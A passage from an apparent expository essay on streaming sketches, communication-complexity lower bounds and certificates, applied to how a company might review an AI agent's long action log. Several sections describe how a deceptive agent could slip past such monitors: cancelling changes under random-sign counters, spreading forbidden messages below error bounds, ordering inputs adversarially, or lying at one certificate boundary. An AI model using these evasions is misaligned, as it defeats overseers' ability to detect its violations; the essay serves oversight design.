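The method also helps with the earlier example, where file editing was the agent's most used tool overall but came first in neither piece. With two counters per worker, adding the counts gives eight edits, five emails and five payments, and subtracting the third largest count, five, from each leaves {edits: 3}. However, this summary proves only that the agent edited files between three and eight times, not that editing was its most frequent action.

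This merge is not strictly associative. If three workers with one counter each report {a:1}, {b:1} and {c:1}, merging the first two leaves nothing, so the final summary is {c:1}. Merging the last two first gives {a:1}. Both summaries are within the error bound, so the company can still merge in any order, but two runs of the same review may give different reports.

### Sketches that merge by addition

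Other sketches avoid merge errors altogether. Write $x$ for the full table of counts in one piece, with one entry for every possible customer, and $y$ for the table in another. A linear sketch multiplies the table by a fixed matrix $A$ with far fewer rows than the table has entries, so that $Ax$ is a short list of numbers. Since

$$A(x + y) = Ax + Ay,$$

adding two sketches gives exactly the sketch that one worker would have made from both pieces. The sketch answers questions only approximately, but merging contributes none of the error.

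*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a sketch by Alon, Matias and Szegedy that needs only one number. It estimates the sum of the squared counts, which measures how concentrated activity is. One message to each of a thousand customers gives 1,000, while a thousand messages to one customer give 1,000,000. Each customer gets a random plus or minus sign, and the worker adds up the counts with those signs. The square of that total is the estimate.

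With a minus for customer d and a plus for everyone else, the two pieces above give the first worker 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 and the second 2 − 5 + 2 = −1. The merged counter is 10, so the estimate is its square, 100. The true counts are 8, 4, 1, 5 and 2, and their squares add up to 110. Other signs give estimates between 0 and 400, but the average over all possible signs is exactly 110, because the squares always contribute 110 and each cross term is positive as often as it is negative. A practical sketch therefore keeps many counters with independent signs and averages their estimates.

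All workers must use the same signs, or the sum is meaningless. They can subtract as well as add, so a refund can cancel a payment. A company could also estimate how much the agent's own ledger differs from the bank's records by subtracting a sketch of the bank's records from a sketch of the ledger, without matching individual entries.

When a stream can delete data as well as add it, linear sketches do almost as well as any other streaming algorithm. Kallaugher and Price (2019), in *Separations and Equivalences between Turnstile Streaming and Linear Sketching*, describe earlier proofs that any algorithm able to handle arbitrarily long streams of additions and deletions is equivalent to a linear sketch. Jiang, Liu and Yu (2026), in *Turnstile Streaming Algorithms Might (Still) as Well Be Linear Sketches*, study streams of polynomial length, which are more realistic. But Kallaugher and Price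 found problems for which a linear sketch needs exponentially more space than a streaming algorithm if the stream is short enough or its counts stay small enough.

Another easy merge estimates the number of *different* customers, for which partial counts fail and lists of names get long. A hash function assigns each name a random-looking number between 0 and 1, always the same for the same name. Each worker reports the 100 smallest numbers in their piece. The merger pools two reports, removes repeats and keeps the 100 smallest. If the 100th smallest number at the end is 0.02, the whole range should contain about 99 / 0.02 = 4,950 customers, with a typical error of around 10%. This merge is idempotent as well as associative and commutative, so overlap between pieces doesn't change the estimate.

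### Medians and other quantiles

A quantile is the value at a given position in the sorted data. The median is the 50% quantile, and only one payment in a hundred exceeds the 99% quantile. Quantile sketches estimate ranks, such as how many payments were $40 or less.

*Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (Karnin, Lang and Liberty, 2016) describes the compactor, the building block of many quantile sketches. When its list is full, a compactor sorts the items, keeps every second one and counts each kept item twice. A coin toss decides whether it keeps the odd or even positions. If the payments are $10, $20, $40, $50, $70 and $90, the odd positions hold $10, $40 and $70, and the even positions hold $20, $50 and $90. Three payments are $40 or less, but the odd positions give an estimate of four and the even positions give two. For payments of $50 or less, both give the correct count of four.

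When the list of survivors fills up, the sketch compacts it too, so that each item stands for four original items, then eight, and so on. Merging two sketches means pooling the lists at the same level and compacting any that are too long. If lists hold $k$ items, each level can shift a rank by up to about $n/k$ in total, because higher levels make larger errors but compact less often. In the worst case the errors from different levels add up, so twenty levels produce twenty times the error of one.

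Because of the coin tosses, each error is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, so most of the errors cancel. The many small, independent errors at the lower levels add very little in total, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the top few levels. Agarwal and colleagues used this to build the first mergeable quantile sketch whose size depends only on the error and not on the number of items or possible values. Karnin and colleagues shrank the sketch by giving the lower levels shorter lists.

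The table compares the main results. Sizes are in stored numbers, up to a constant factor and for a fixed chance of failure. $U$ is the number of possible values, and $R$ is the rank in question.

| Sketch | Uses randomness | Error in rank | Size | Mergeable in any tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q-digest | no | $\varepsilon n$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log U$ | yes |
| Greenwald–Khanna | no | $\varepsilon n$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log(\varepsilon n)$ | not known |
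| Manku, Rajagopalan and Lindsay | no | $\varepsilon n$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log^2(\varepsilon n)$ | yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | yes | $\varepsilon n$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log^{1.5}\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ | yes |
| Karnin and colleagues | yes | $\varepsilon n$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ | yes |
| ReqSketch | yes | $\varepsilon R$ | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log^{1.5}(\varepsilon n)$ | yes |

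The third row is surprising because Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that any mergeable quantile sketch that uses no randomness and only compares items with one another must grow in proportion to the data. Yet Karnin and colleagues, and Domes and Veselý (2026) in *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability*, list the older sketch by Manku, Rajagopalan and Lindsay as mergeable. The conjecture is false if they are right.

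*Optimal quantile estimation* (Gupta, Singhal and Wu, 2024) gives a sketch of size $1/\varepsilon$ without randomness by using the fact that most real data are whole numbers from a limited range. According to Domes and Veselý, though, nobody has proved that this sketch can be merged in an arbitrary tree.

Other work improves accuracy at the extremes. With an error of 0.1% of a million payments, a sketch can't distinguish the largest payment from the 1,000th largest. A relative-error sketch limits the error to a share of the rank, counted here from the top. At 1%, it places the 100th largest payment to within one position and finds the largest exactly. Domes and Veselý's sketch does this, can be merged in any tree, and for large data sets needs less space than ReqSketch, previously the best mergeable relative-error sketch. Its size is close to a proven lower limit. In early tests on sketches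 built by merging, it also had about half of ReqSketch's error.

Many practitioners instead use t-digest, which supports merging and is usually very accurate. It has no worst-case guarantee, and Domes and Veselý point out that some inputs make its error almost arbitrarily large.

### Merging without a guarantee

Suppose that a language model merges written reports, as in the recursive summaries of novels, and that each round of merging keeps a relevant fact with probability 0.95. If the rounds are independent, the fact survives six rounds with probability $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$. Merging 1,000 pieces takes ten rounds, which the fact survives with probability 0.60. To keep the fact with probability 0.95 over ten rounds, each round would have to keep it with probability 0.995.

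The company could merge ten reports at a time, which takes only three rounds. This would raise the figure to 0.86 if merging ten reports were as reliable as merging two, which seems unlikely. These numbers are illustrative, and only experiments can show what real models lose.

A written summary also doesn't show how much it left out, because a report that omits a fact can look identical to a report on a piece that never contained it. By contrast, anyone who has a Misra–Gries summary and knows $n$ can work out the largest possible error in any count.

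Part of a written report could have a similar safeguard. Each worker could list the ten most severe findings in their piece, then add the severity of the worst finding they left off. The merger would keep the ten most severe findings from both lists and update the last figure to the highest severity dropped so far. Agarwal and colleagues note that summaries which keep the top $k$ values merge easily. Applying this to a review is an inference, based on the fact that a finding among the ten worst overall is also among the ten worst in its own piece, so it is never dropped. The reader would know that no omitted finding scored higher than the stated figure, though the scores themselves could still be wrong.

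### Why sketches miss rare events

The implications of these results for oversight are again inferences. The first is that sketches are good at describing an agent's habits and bad at finding its single worst act. In a record of a million events, an error of 0.1% covers 1,000 events. In the Misra–Gries example, customer c received one message, and the first merge removed c from the summary. If that message leaked the company's trade secrets, the summary lost the most important event in the record.

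Adding counters doesn't solve this. To guarantee that no event disappears, the error would have to be below one event in a million, which takes about a million counters and makes the summary as long as the record. Relative-error sketches preserve extremes, but only of whatever number the workers recorded. A $200 payment to the wrong person is near the middle of the payments by size, so no quantile sketch will distinguish it from the correct ones.

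The question "did any violation occur?" needs no sketch. Each worker returns one bit, yes or no, and the merge is a logical OR, which gives yes if any worker answered yes. The merge is exact even if only one action in a million is a violation, and neither the order of merging nor overlap between pieces changes the result.

All of this depends on the workers' accuracy. If the worker with the decisive piece has a 20% chance of overlooking the violation, the whole review has a 20% chance of missing it. False alarms are worse because any one of them decides the verdict. With 1,000 workers, even a 1% false alarm rate per worker would condemn nearly every innocent agent. The company would want workers to attach the actions they flagged so that someone can recheck them.

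### Who chooses the input

The second consequence is that the usual guarantees for randomised sketches may not hold when agents have something to hide. These guarantees assume that whoever produces the data does so without knowing the sketch's random choices. Woodruff and Zhou give the example of an internet provider that uses a sketch to spot suspicious traffic. When the provider blocks some of that traffic, the attackers learn something about what the sketch detects and change their behaviour. Their new traffic then depends on the sketch's earlier answers, and so indirectly on its random choices, which means the guarantee no longer applies. The same thing can happen without malice, for instance when a user's next query depends on the last answer.

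In the sketch with random signs, an agent that knows suppliers a and b both have a plus can move $100 from a's ledger entry to b's without changing the counter. A sketch with many counters has the same weakness, because it has fewer counters than the table has entries, so some changes to the table leave every counter the same. An agent that doesn't know the signs is very unlikely to make such a change by accident.

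Sketches that use no randomness are safe in this respect because they are correct on every possible input, whoever chose it, as Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*. Misra–Gries is one such sketch, although an agent that knows its error bound can still stay below it by spreading forbidden messages over many recipients. For other questions, including the number of distinct items, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that any small sketch must use randomness. Random samples remain fairly reliable if they are somewhat larger than usual.

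An adversary who can keep changing the data and watching the answers can eventually make a small linear sketch with fixed random choices fail. Recent algorithms avoid this by giving up linearity and drawing fresh random numbers as they run. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives small robust algorithms of this kind for many statistics, including the number of different items. For the sum of squared counts, *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra memory needed for robustness to almost nothing. But these algorithms read a single stream, and without linearity their summaries can no longer be merged by simple addition.

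*$L_p$ Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes protocols that stay accurate under such attacks when data arrive at many sites. The simplest protocol keeps several independent sketches and reveals each one's estimate only when the monitored total has grown by a set factor. This requires extra communication.

A company that reviews a finished record has an easier task because it can draw the random choices after the agent has stopped, so the agent's actions can't depend on them. It loses this advantage if it reviews the agent during the run and blocks some of its actions, or if it reuses the random choices for the next agent after the first one's developers have seen the results. Training an agent on the verdicts of a fixed sketch would be riskier still, since the agent would make many attempts and get a verdict after each.

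## Theorems that no small summary exists

The company's fourth question was whether any two of its agent's statements contradict each other. None of the sketches above can answer it, and a proof of a few lines shows that no short summary of each piece can. The proof doesn't rule out other ways of dividing the work, and a simple one works for this question.

### Counting the versions of half a record

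Suppose a record is split into a left half and a right half. One worker reads the left half and sends a summary to a second worker, who must give the verdict. This is easier than merging two summaries, because the second worker has the whole right half instead of a summary of it. If the left summary has to be long even in this case, it has to be long in a merge tree too.

Suppose the left half tells some customers that the agent has deleted their files, and the right half quotes from one customer's file. With two customers, Ana and Ben, the left half has four versions:

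| Customers told of a deletion | Right half quotes Ana's file | Right half quotes Ben's file |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | fine | fine |
| Ana | contradiction | fine |
| Ben | fine | contradiction |
| both | contradiction | contradiction |

No two rows are the same, so swapping one version for another would change the verdict for some right half. Each version therefore needs its own summary under the interchangeability test, and distinguishing four summaries takes two bits.

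The same reasoning works for any question. Suppose the left half has $2^n$ versions, and for every two of them, some right half makes their correct verdicts differ. Then no two versions can share a summary. Only $2^n - 1$ bit strings are shorter than $n$ bits, so at least one version needs a summary of $n$ bits or more. With $n$ customers, there are $2^n$ possible sets of customers the agent may have told about a deletion, so at least one of them needs a summary of $n$ bits or more.

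Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, gives this argument for set disjointness, where two people each hold a subset of the same $n$ items and want to know whether the subsets overlap. It is the standard hard problem of communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute an answer from separate inputs. Other questions about the same data can require very few bits. For example, one bit from each half is enough to tell whether the agent sent an odd or even number of messages. Roughgarden notes that lower bounds of this kind do not depend on any unproved conjecture.

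Using randomness and accepting a small chance of error does not help here, although it lets sketches get around many exact bounds. Suppose a short random summary let the second worker answer any question of the form "did the agent tell customer $i$ of a deletion?" correctly with probability 2/3. The first worker could send several independent summaries, and the second could take the majority answer to each question. The chance of error falls so quickly with the number of summaries that a number proportional to $\log n$ would probably make all $n$ answers right at once. The summaries would then reveal the whole set, which takes about $n$ bits to describe. Each summary must therefore have at least about $n/\log n$ bits, and a longer proof removes the logarithm.

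Conversation does not help either. *Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021) uses a theorem of Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, which shows that any exchange that is right with probability 2/3 takes a number of bits proportional to $n$. This holds even if both parties have infinite computing power, so using more capable models doesn't avoid the bound. Randomness does help with some questions that look similar. *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) contrasts disjointness with checking whether two $K$-bit strings are identical, which takes about $K$ bits without randomness but only about $\log K$ with it. Two offices can confirm that their copies of a record agree by comparing short fingerprints, but they can't find a single overlap between two lists that way.

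How much this matters depends on the number of items. One bit for each of 10,000 customers takes up 1,250 bytes, which is less than a page of text. But an agent can make claims about anything, and no list covers every possible claim. The number of bits needed then depends on $k$, the number of claims in each half. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains a protocol by Håstad and Wigderson that needs at most a constant multiple of $k$ bits, however many claims are possible. Both workers hold the same long list of random sets of claims. The first worker names the first set on the list that contains all $k$ of her claims. About one set in $2^k$ does, so its position takes about $k$ bits. The second worker discards every claim outside that set, which is about half of them if the two halves don't overlap, and the workers then swap roles. The messages keep shrinking, so the total stays proportional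 to $k$.

A worker who sends only one message needs more bits, at least about $k \log k$, according to *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013). So in practice a worker can't do much better than list the claims in shorthand. If each of the company's 1,000 pieces contains 200 claims, the last merge has to compare two lists of about 100,000 claims each.

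The bound also applies to other questions. Suppose each half of a record mentions some customers, once each. The highest count for any customer is 2 if the halves share a customer and 1 if they don't. A summary that estimated this count to within 20% would therefore show whether they share one, so it can't be short. Misra–Gries summaries don't contradict this, because their error is far larger than 1 when every count is this low. An exact count of different customers would also show whether the halves share any, because it is lower than the sum of the two halves' counts by the number they share. Short summaries therefore only estimate the number of different customers.

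### The exact median and extra passes

The counting argument also explains why the exact median is hard. Suppose the left half contains payments of $20, $50 and $90. If the right half contains $1 and $2, the median of all five is $20. If it contains $1 and $999, the median is $50, and if it contains $998 and $999, the median is $90. However many payments the left half contains, each of them is the median for some right half, so the left summary has to determine every payment.

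A company that keeps the record can read it more than once. Munro and Paterson (1980), in *Selection and Sorting with Limited Storage*, worked out how much this helps a program that can only compare numbers. To find the median of $N$ numbers in one pass, the program must store about $N/2$ of them. With $P$ passes, it needs room for roughly $N^{1/P}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million payments, that means 500,001 numbers in one pass, but on the order of 1,000 in two passes and 100 in three.

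The first pass keeps a well-spread sample and uses it to choose two values that the median must lie between. The second pass counts the payments outside this range and samples only those inside it. Later passes narrow the range in the same way until the remaining candidates fit in storage.

To prove that no method does much better, Munro and Paterson imagine an adversary who knows the program and chooses the order of the payments. Whenever the program drops a payment to make room, the adversary gives the next payment the same position the dropped one had relative to everything still in storage, so the program can't determine which of the two is larger. If the program has room for $S$ payments, one pass leaves a group of at least about $N/2S$ dropped payments that it has never compared with one another. The median of this group is the median of the whole record, so the next pass has to solve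 the same problem on the smaller group.

If the payments come in random order, a one-pass algorithm can find the median with high probability by storing only about $\sqrt N$ of them. But an agent's payments don't come in random order, and an agent that is hiding something might choose the order.

Several rounds of messages between two workers help in much the same way as several passes. If each worker holds $n$ payments and they share at most $g$ values per round, *A nearly optimal randomized algorithm for explorable heap selection* (2022) proves that the expected number of rounds grows at least as fast as $\log n / \log(g+1)$, even if the workers use randomness. Both this result and Munro and Paterson's assume that workers only compare payments. *Finding the Median (Obliviously) with Bounded Space* (2015) proves a weaker bound for programs that may also hash the numbers or compute anything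 else from them, as long as the order in which they read the input doesn't depend on the data.

### Giving each worker two pieces

The company can still split up the search for contradictions if it gives each worker two pieces of the record at a time. A record cut into 100 pieces has 4,950 pairs to check, plus 100 checks for contradictions within a single piece. Each of the 5,050 checks returns yes or no, and an OR merges the answers. Any contradiction between two statements falls within one of the checks, so splitting the record doesn't lose the answer.

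Each piece takes part in 100 checks, so workers must read the whole record 100 times. With 1,000 pieces there would be 500,500 checks and 1,000 readings, and a false alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Bigger pieces reduce the repeated reading, as long as a worker can handle two of them. The company can also sort the statements by customer before it cuts the record, which puts both sides of a contradiction about one customer into the same piece. This works only if someone can tell in advance which statements belong together.

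Some contradictions appear only when three statements are compared together. For example, an agent may write that a parcel left on Monday, that delivery takes exactly two days, and that the parcel arrived on Friday. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. The company would have to check 161,700 sets of three to catch every such case among 100 pieces.

In an extreme example from *PACE* (2026), the question is whether three fair coin tosses give an odd number of heads. All three results together settle it, but any two leave the answer at exactly fifty-fifty, so checking pairs is useless. Yet merging summaries works perfectly, because each piece needs only one bit to record whether its own number of heads is odd. Contradictions have no short summary, but checking pairs of pieces is enough to find them. A designer who has ruled out either merging summaries or checking pairs should still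 try the other.

### Connections between accounts

Some questions have a fairly short summary even though they seem to need the whole record at once. Suppose the company wants to know whether payments connect all of its 5,000 accounts into one network, directly or through other accounts. Each worker goes through one piece of the record and lists a payment only if the payments already listed don't connect its two accounts. The listed payments never form a loop, so there are at most 4,999 of them, however many payments the piece contains. The merger pools two lists and applies the same rule. The answer is exact because leaving out a payment between accounts that are already connected never changes it.

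The method fails when connections can disappear, for instance when the company revokes one account's access to another, because a connection that a worker left off the list may later be the only one left. Linear sketches can handle this case. Each account has a table with an entry for every possible connection, and each existing connection appears as +1 in the table of one of its accounts and −1 in the table of the other. Adding up the tables for a group of accounts cancels every connection inside the group and leaves only those that lead out of it. A short linear sketch of the sum is enough to find one of these. The merger can therefore find a connection out of each group, join the groups, and repeat with a fresh sketch until no connections lead out. The total size of the sketches is proportional to the number of accounts, apart from logarithmic factors.

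Direction makes the problem much harder. Suppose the company asks whether money could have moved from account $s$ to account $t$ by following the direction of payments, ignoring dates. The left half contains payments from $n$ senders to $n$ receivers, in any of $2^{n^2}$ patterns. The right half adds one payment from $s$ to a sender and one from a receiver to $t$. Money can get through only if that sender paid that receiver, so each pattern needs a different summary, which takes $n^2$ bits. With 2,500 senders and 2,500 receivers, that is 6.25 million bits, compared with about 130,000 for a list of 4,999 undirected connections.

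### What groups of agents must send one another

So far, the bounds have mostly concerned the length of messages. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, also consider waiting time. They study groups of Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. An input of $N$ items reaches $w$ agents in equal parts, and at each step an agent can write one token of its own reasoning or send one token to others. Depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. Communication is the number of messages. Up to constant factors, three kinds of task have these costs:

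| Task | Depth | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: look up one entry | constant | constant |
| State tracking: follow a state through $N$ changes | $N/w + \log w$ | $w$ |
| Multi-hop: answer $k$ questions, each based on the last answer | $k$ | $k$ |

Recall is fast because a Transformer can compare a question with all the entries in its context in a single step. Every agent is given the question, and the one that has the matching entry returns it. More agents can therefore cover a longer record with no extra delay.

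For state tracking, the agents compose maps from starting state to ending state, as in the rule about secrets and approvals. Each agent works through its own $N/w$ changes, and the agents then merge their results in a tree. With a million changes and 1,000 agents, this takes on the order of 1,000 steps instead of a million. The proof that agents can't track state with fewer messages assumes that the changes form a nontrivial group, which means roughly that each change has another that undoes it. Every part of the record can then affect the result, so every agent has to send something. The rule about secrets doesn't meet this assumption, because no later change can undo a violation, so the proof doesn't rule out a method that checks this rule with fewer messages.

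A multi-hop question might be "who manages the employee who approved the supplier on invoice 881?" Someone has to find the supplier first, then the approver, then the manager. If different agents hold these facts, the agents have to take turns. To prove this, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues split the relevant facts between two agents and use an earlier result on combining $k$ rearrangements of five objects. If one agent knows the odd-numbered rearrangements and the other knows the even-numbered ones, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to $k$. The bound on communication is tight, and the bound on depth is tight up to a logarithmic factor.

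The delay in multi-hop questions depends on the limit of one token per message. If agents could send whole tables of facts, they could combine the tables in pairs and finish in about $\log_2 k$ rounds, but their messages would be much longer.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that adding agents can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, because one agent could do all the agents' work in turn. Nor can agents save time on a growing input while sending only a constant number of messages. If a constant number of messages is enough however finely the input is split, a single agent can already do the task in a constant number of steps. In tests with two Llama models, resource use broadly matched these predictions.

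### Bounds from late 2026

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) uses classical bounds to explain failures in groups of language models. In one of its tasks, one agent holds a manual with $K$ yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. If the first agent sends a single message without knowing the question, it needs a number of bits proportional to $K$. If the second agent first asks its question, about $\log_2 K$ bits for the question and one for the answer are enough, or 11 bits for a manual with 1,024 entries.

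Another of their examples shows that a perfectly accurate report can be worthless. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely in both cases. If the agents report only the probability that the two match, both correctly report 50% whatever they have seen. Chu and Shen measure such a loss as

$$\Delta_P = I(Y; U \mid S, P^*)$$

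The loss is the information that the agents' private evidence $U$ adds about the answer $Y$ for someone who already has the agents' exact probabilities $P^*$ and any shared information $S$. Here it is one bit, which is all there was to know about $Y$.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the software around a model that decides what the model reads, stores and does next. One of its theorems states that the number of calls to the model, multiplied by the number of items each call can take in, must be at least the number of items the task requires someone to read. If each call can take in 1,000 actions, the company needs at least 1,000 calls to confirm that none of a million actions broke a rule, unless other tools do some of the reading.

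They also consider a table of $n$ entries in which each entry gives the position of the next one to read. A program that can jump straight to any entry follows $k$ of these pointers in $k$ reads. A theorem shows that a program that has to scroll through the table, and reads only entries that earlier ones have pointed to, must scroll a distance proportional to $kn$ on average, for $k$ up to a quarter of $n$.

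Much less is certain about programs that may read ahead. Such a program can choose a few landmark entries, scan repeatedly to find where the pointers from each one lead, and later use the results as shortcuts. With working memory for $C$ entries, it scrolls a distance of at most about $n^2/C$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that no program with so little memory can do much better than the smaller of $kn$ and $n^2/C$. They have proved only that programs that read ahead must scroll a distance at least proportional to $n$.

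### No short summary, no fast method, no known method

Someone who calls a task impossible to divide may mean that no short summary exists, that extra workers can't make it much faster, or only that nobody knows how to divide it. A task with no short summary can still go much faster with extra workers. The search for contradictions has no short summary, but all 5,050 checks can run at the same time.

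Some tasks take little memory to check in order but are hard to split. Suppose the agent runs a program that replaces a 256-bit number with a scrambled version of itself a million times. A reviewer who replays the program from the start needs to remember only the current number. A worker who starts in the middle doesn't know that number, and a table of results for every possible starting number would have $2^{256}$ entries. Nobody knows a shortcut for a good scrambling function, though no theorem rules one out. If the record contains the number after every 1,000 steps, 1,000 workers can each check one stretch.

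Computer scientists call a problem inherently sequential if they believe that extra processors can't speed it up much. The usual evidence is that the problem is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a single computer can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A P-complete problem is in P, and a fast parallel method for it would give one for every other problem in P. A parallel method is fast if its time grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length, using a polynomial number of processors.

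Most researchers doubt that there is a fast parallel method for computing the output of a large circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, where each gate uses the results of earlier ones, but nobody has proved that no such method exists. A reviewer who had to recompute a long chain of the agent's decisions, each depending on earlier ones in an arbitrary way, could face the same problem. The claim that such a review must be slow would rest on this unproved assumption, whereas the bounds on set disjointness hold whether or not it is true.

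The company's fifth question is whether the agent's work amounts to a hidden plan. The counting argument requires a definition of which records contain a hidden plan, and nobody has a general definition that is precise enough. Nobody has therefore proved whether a short summary exists. There are answers for narrower definitions. If a plan means a few known steps in a known order, workers can compose short maps. If it means two actions that are harmful only together, they can check pairs. If it means a directed chain of payments to an account the agent controls, the summary may need a number of bits proportional to the square of the number of accounts.

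*Global Coherence* (2026) shows that, under any definition, a group of agents cannot distinguish two situations in which their combined observations are exactly the same. The agents' first messages depend only on what they observed, and later messages depend only on that and on earlier messages. By induction, the whole discussion is the same in both situations, however many agents or rounds there are, and so is the verdict. If a click farm and an honest test of a web page leave identical records, the company has to look for evidence outside the record, for example by asking the advertiser.

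## Theorems on follow-up questions and supplied certificates

In a merge tree, each worker writes one summary without knowing what the others have found. A company can relax this restriction by letting whoever decides the verdict ask follow-up questions. It can also require the agent to supply extra information that makes its record easier to check. With the right extra information, some questions that need a huge summary in a merge tree become easy to answer, but others stay as hard as before.

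### Asking again after each answer

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study language models that can pause and pass a subquestion to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy isn't given the work that led to the subquestion. It can call further copies, and it returns only its answer, much like the copies of a person in HCH. The scarce resource is context, the amount of text each copy has in view.

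Their main theorem concerns models with a context proportional to $S$, where $S$ is at least the length of the input. These models can solve every problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in $S$:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S)}) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}(O(S), \infty, \infty)$$

The right-hand side is the set of problems that recursive models can solve with that much context. The infinity signs mean there is no limit on how deeply the calls nest or on how much text the copies write in total.

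A simple computer shows why so little context is enough. It has a row of memory cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, moving at most one cell per step. What cell 40 held at step 1,000 depends only on what cells 39, 40 and 41 held at step 999, and on whether the head was at one of them and in what state. To find what cell 40 held, the model calls three copies to ask about those three cells, applies the machine's rule to their answers and returns the result. Each copy asks three questions about step 998, and so on back to step 0, where the answer can be read from the input. No copy needs more than the input, a few short answers, and the numbers of one cell and one step. Twenty binary digits are enough to number a million steps, and forty a trillion, which is why the running time can be exponential in the context.

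How deeply calls can nest affects which problems a model can solve. A model that does all its work in a single context of length $S$ can only solve problems that take time up to about $S^2$. If it repeatedly summarizes its work, it can solve any problem that needs memory $S$, and Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single context does better. Nesting calls to a fixed depth doesn't do better either.

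This is all consistent with the bound on finding contradictions, which limits the total number of bits that workers exchange. Here that total is unlimited, and every copy can see the whole input. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten what a call has to read. The company's record is too long for any one context, so the theorem would apply only if workers could look up single entries in it.

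Even then, the theorem is of little practical help to an overseer. If every question leads to three more and nobody saves the answers, going back just 20 steps takes about 3.5 billion questions. Saving the answers avoids this repetition but requires storing a history of the whole computation. One wrong answer can also spoil every later answer that relies on it. Small models trained to work this way follow long game-tree searches better than models confined to one context, but those searches are far shorter than the computations the theorem allows.

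The subquestions may also mean nothing to a human judge. A person can check that an answer about cell 40 follows from the answers about its neighbours, but can't tell whether those answers are true without asking further questions. The theorem applies only to problems that some program can solve, so it doesn't cover the search for a hidden plan until somebody precisely defines what counts as one.

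### Stating the condition at every boundary

A certificate is extra information, supplied with an answer, that lets a checker confirm the answer with small local tests. The earlier record that showed a scrambled number after every 1,000 steps contained a certificate.

The same approach works for any rule that depends on a state. The company cuts the record into 1,000 pieces and requires the agent to report its state at the end of each one. For the rule about secrets, the state is clear, restricted or broken. Each worker starts from the state reported at the end of the previous piece, reads their piece once, and checks that it leads to the next reported state. An AND merges the verdicts, so the certificate passes only if every worker accepts.

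If all the workers accept, all the statements are true. The company knows the agent's condition at the start, so the first worker's check proves that the first statement is true. The second worker therefore starts from a true condition, and the same reasoning applies through the end of the record. If the agent lies anywhere, its first false statement comes right after a true condition, so the worker who checks that piece will reject it.

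Supplied certificates save a lot of work. When ten secrets each need approval and a rule links them, a worker without a certificate has to fill in a map with at least 1,024 entries. A worker with a certificate follows the piece from a single starting condition. Certificates also let workers count the days that the agent finished with no open support tickets, which is impossible with summaries of fixed size. If the agent states the number of open tickets at each boundary, each worker can check that number and count the days in their own piece, and adding the counts gives the total.

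But the company can't save more work by checking only some of the links. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in piece 400. It can tell the truth about the first 399 pieces, falsely state that it was "clear" at the end of piece 400, and continue from there. Only the link for piece 400 fails. If the company checks 50 of the 1,000 links at random, it has a 5% chance of catching the lie, and it would need to check 950 for a 95% chance. If every lie made at least 100 links fail, 50 random checks would catch it more than 99% of the time.

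### Spreading an error out

Computer scientists have found ways to write a proof so that any false statement in it causes errors in many places. Straight lines illustrate the basic idea. Continuing from 3 and 5 in equal steps gives 3, 5, 7, 9, 11. If the second number is 6 instead, the list becomes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15. Changing the second number changes every number after it, because two different straight lines meet at most once.

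Polynomial curves do the same for longer lists. Exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less passes through 1,000 given values, and two different such polynomials agree in at most 999 places. If the agent has to write out 100,000 points on the curve, changing one of the original values changes at least 99,001 of them.

Probabilistically checkable proofs need more than this because the checker doesn't know what the right curve is. They add tests of whether the points lie on one curve and whether the values behind them obey the rules. The designers arrange these tests so that if the claim is false, a fixed share of them fails, however the proof is written. The PCP theorem states that this is possible for every claim with a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the checker needs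 to read only three randomly chosen bits of the rewritten proof. Those bits catch a false claim with some fixed probability, and repeating the test makes the chance of missing it as small as the checker likes.

This works only for claims with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box, such as a person's judgment. In the company's search for violations, for example, suppose reviewers would judge 999,999 actions harmless and one a violation. The agent can change that one judgment to "harmless" and encode the altered list perfectly. Every test of the encoding then passes, and only a reviewer who looks at that action can discover the lie. The other judgments don't help, because nobody can calculate from them how a reviewer would judge that action.

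Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single untrusted party can prove some results that depend on a black box. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the black box's answers change. For robust computations, one of their protocols needs a number of human judgments proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many judgments the full computation uses. The protocol is useful for longer computations in which each question depends on earlier answers. For a simpler question, such as whether most of the messages from a company's agent were polite, a simple random sample could be enough.

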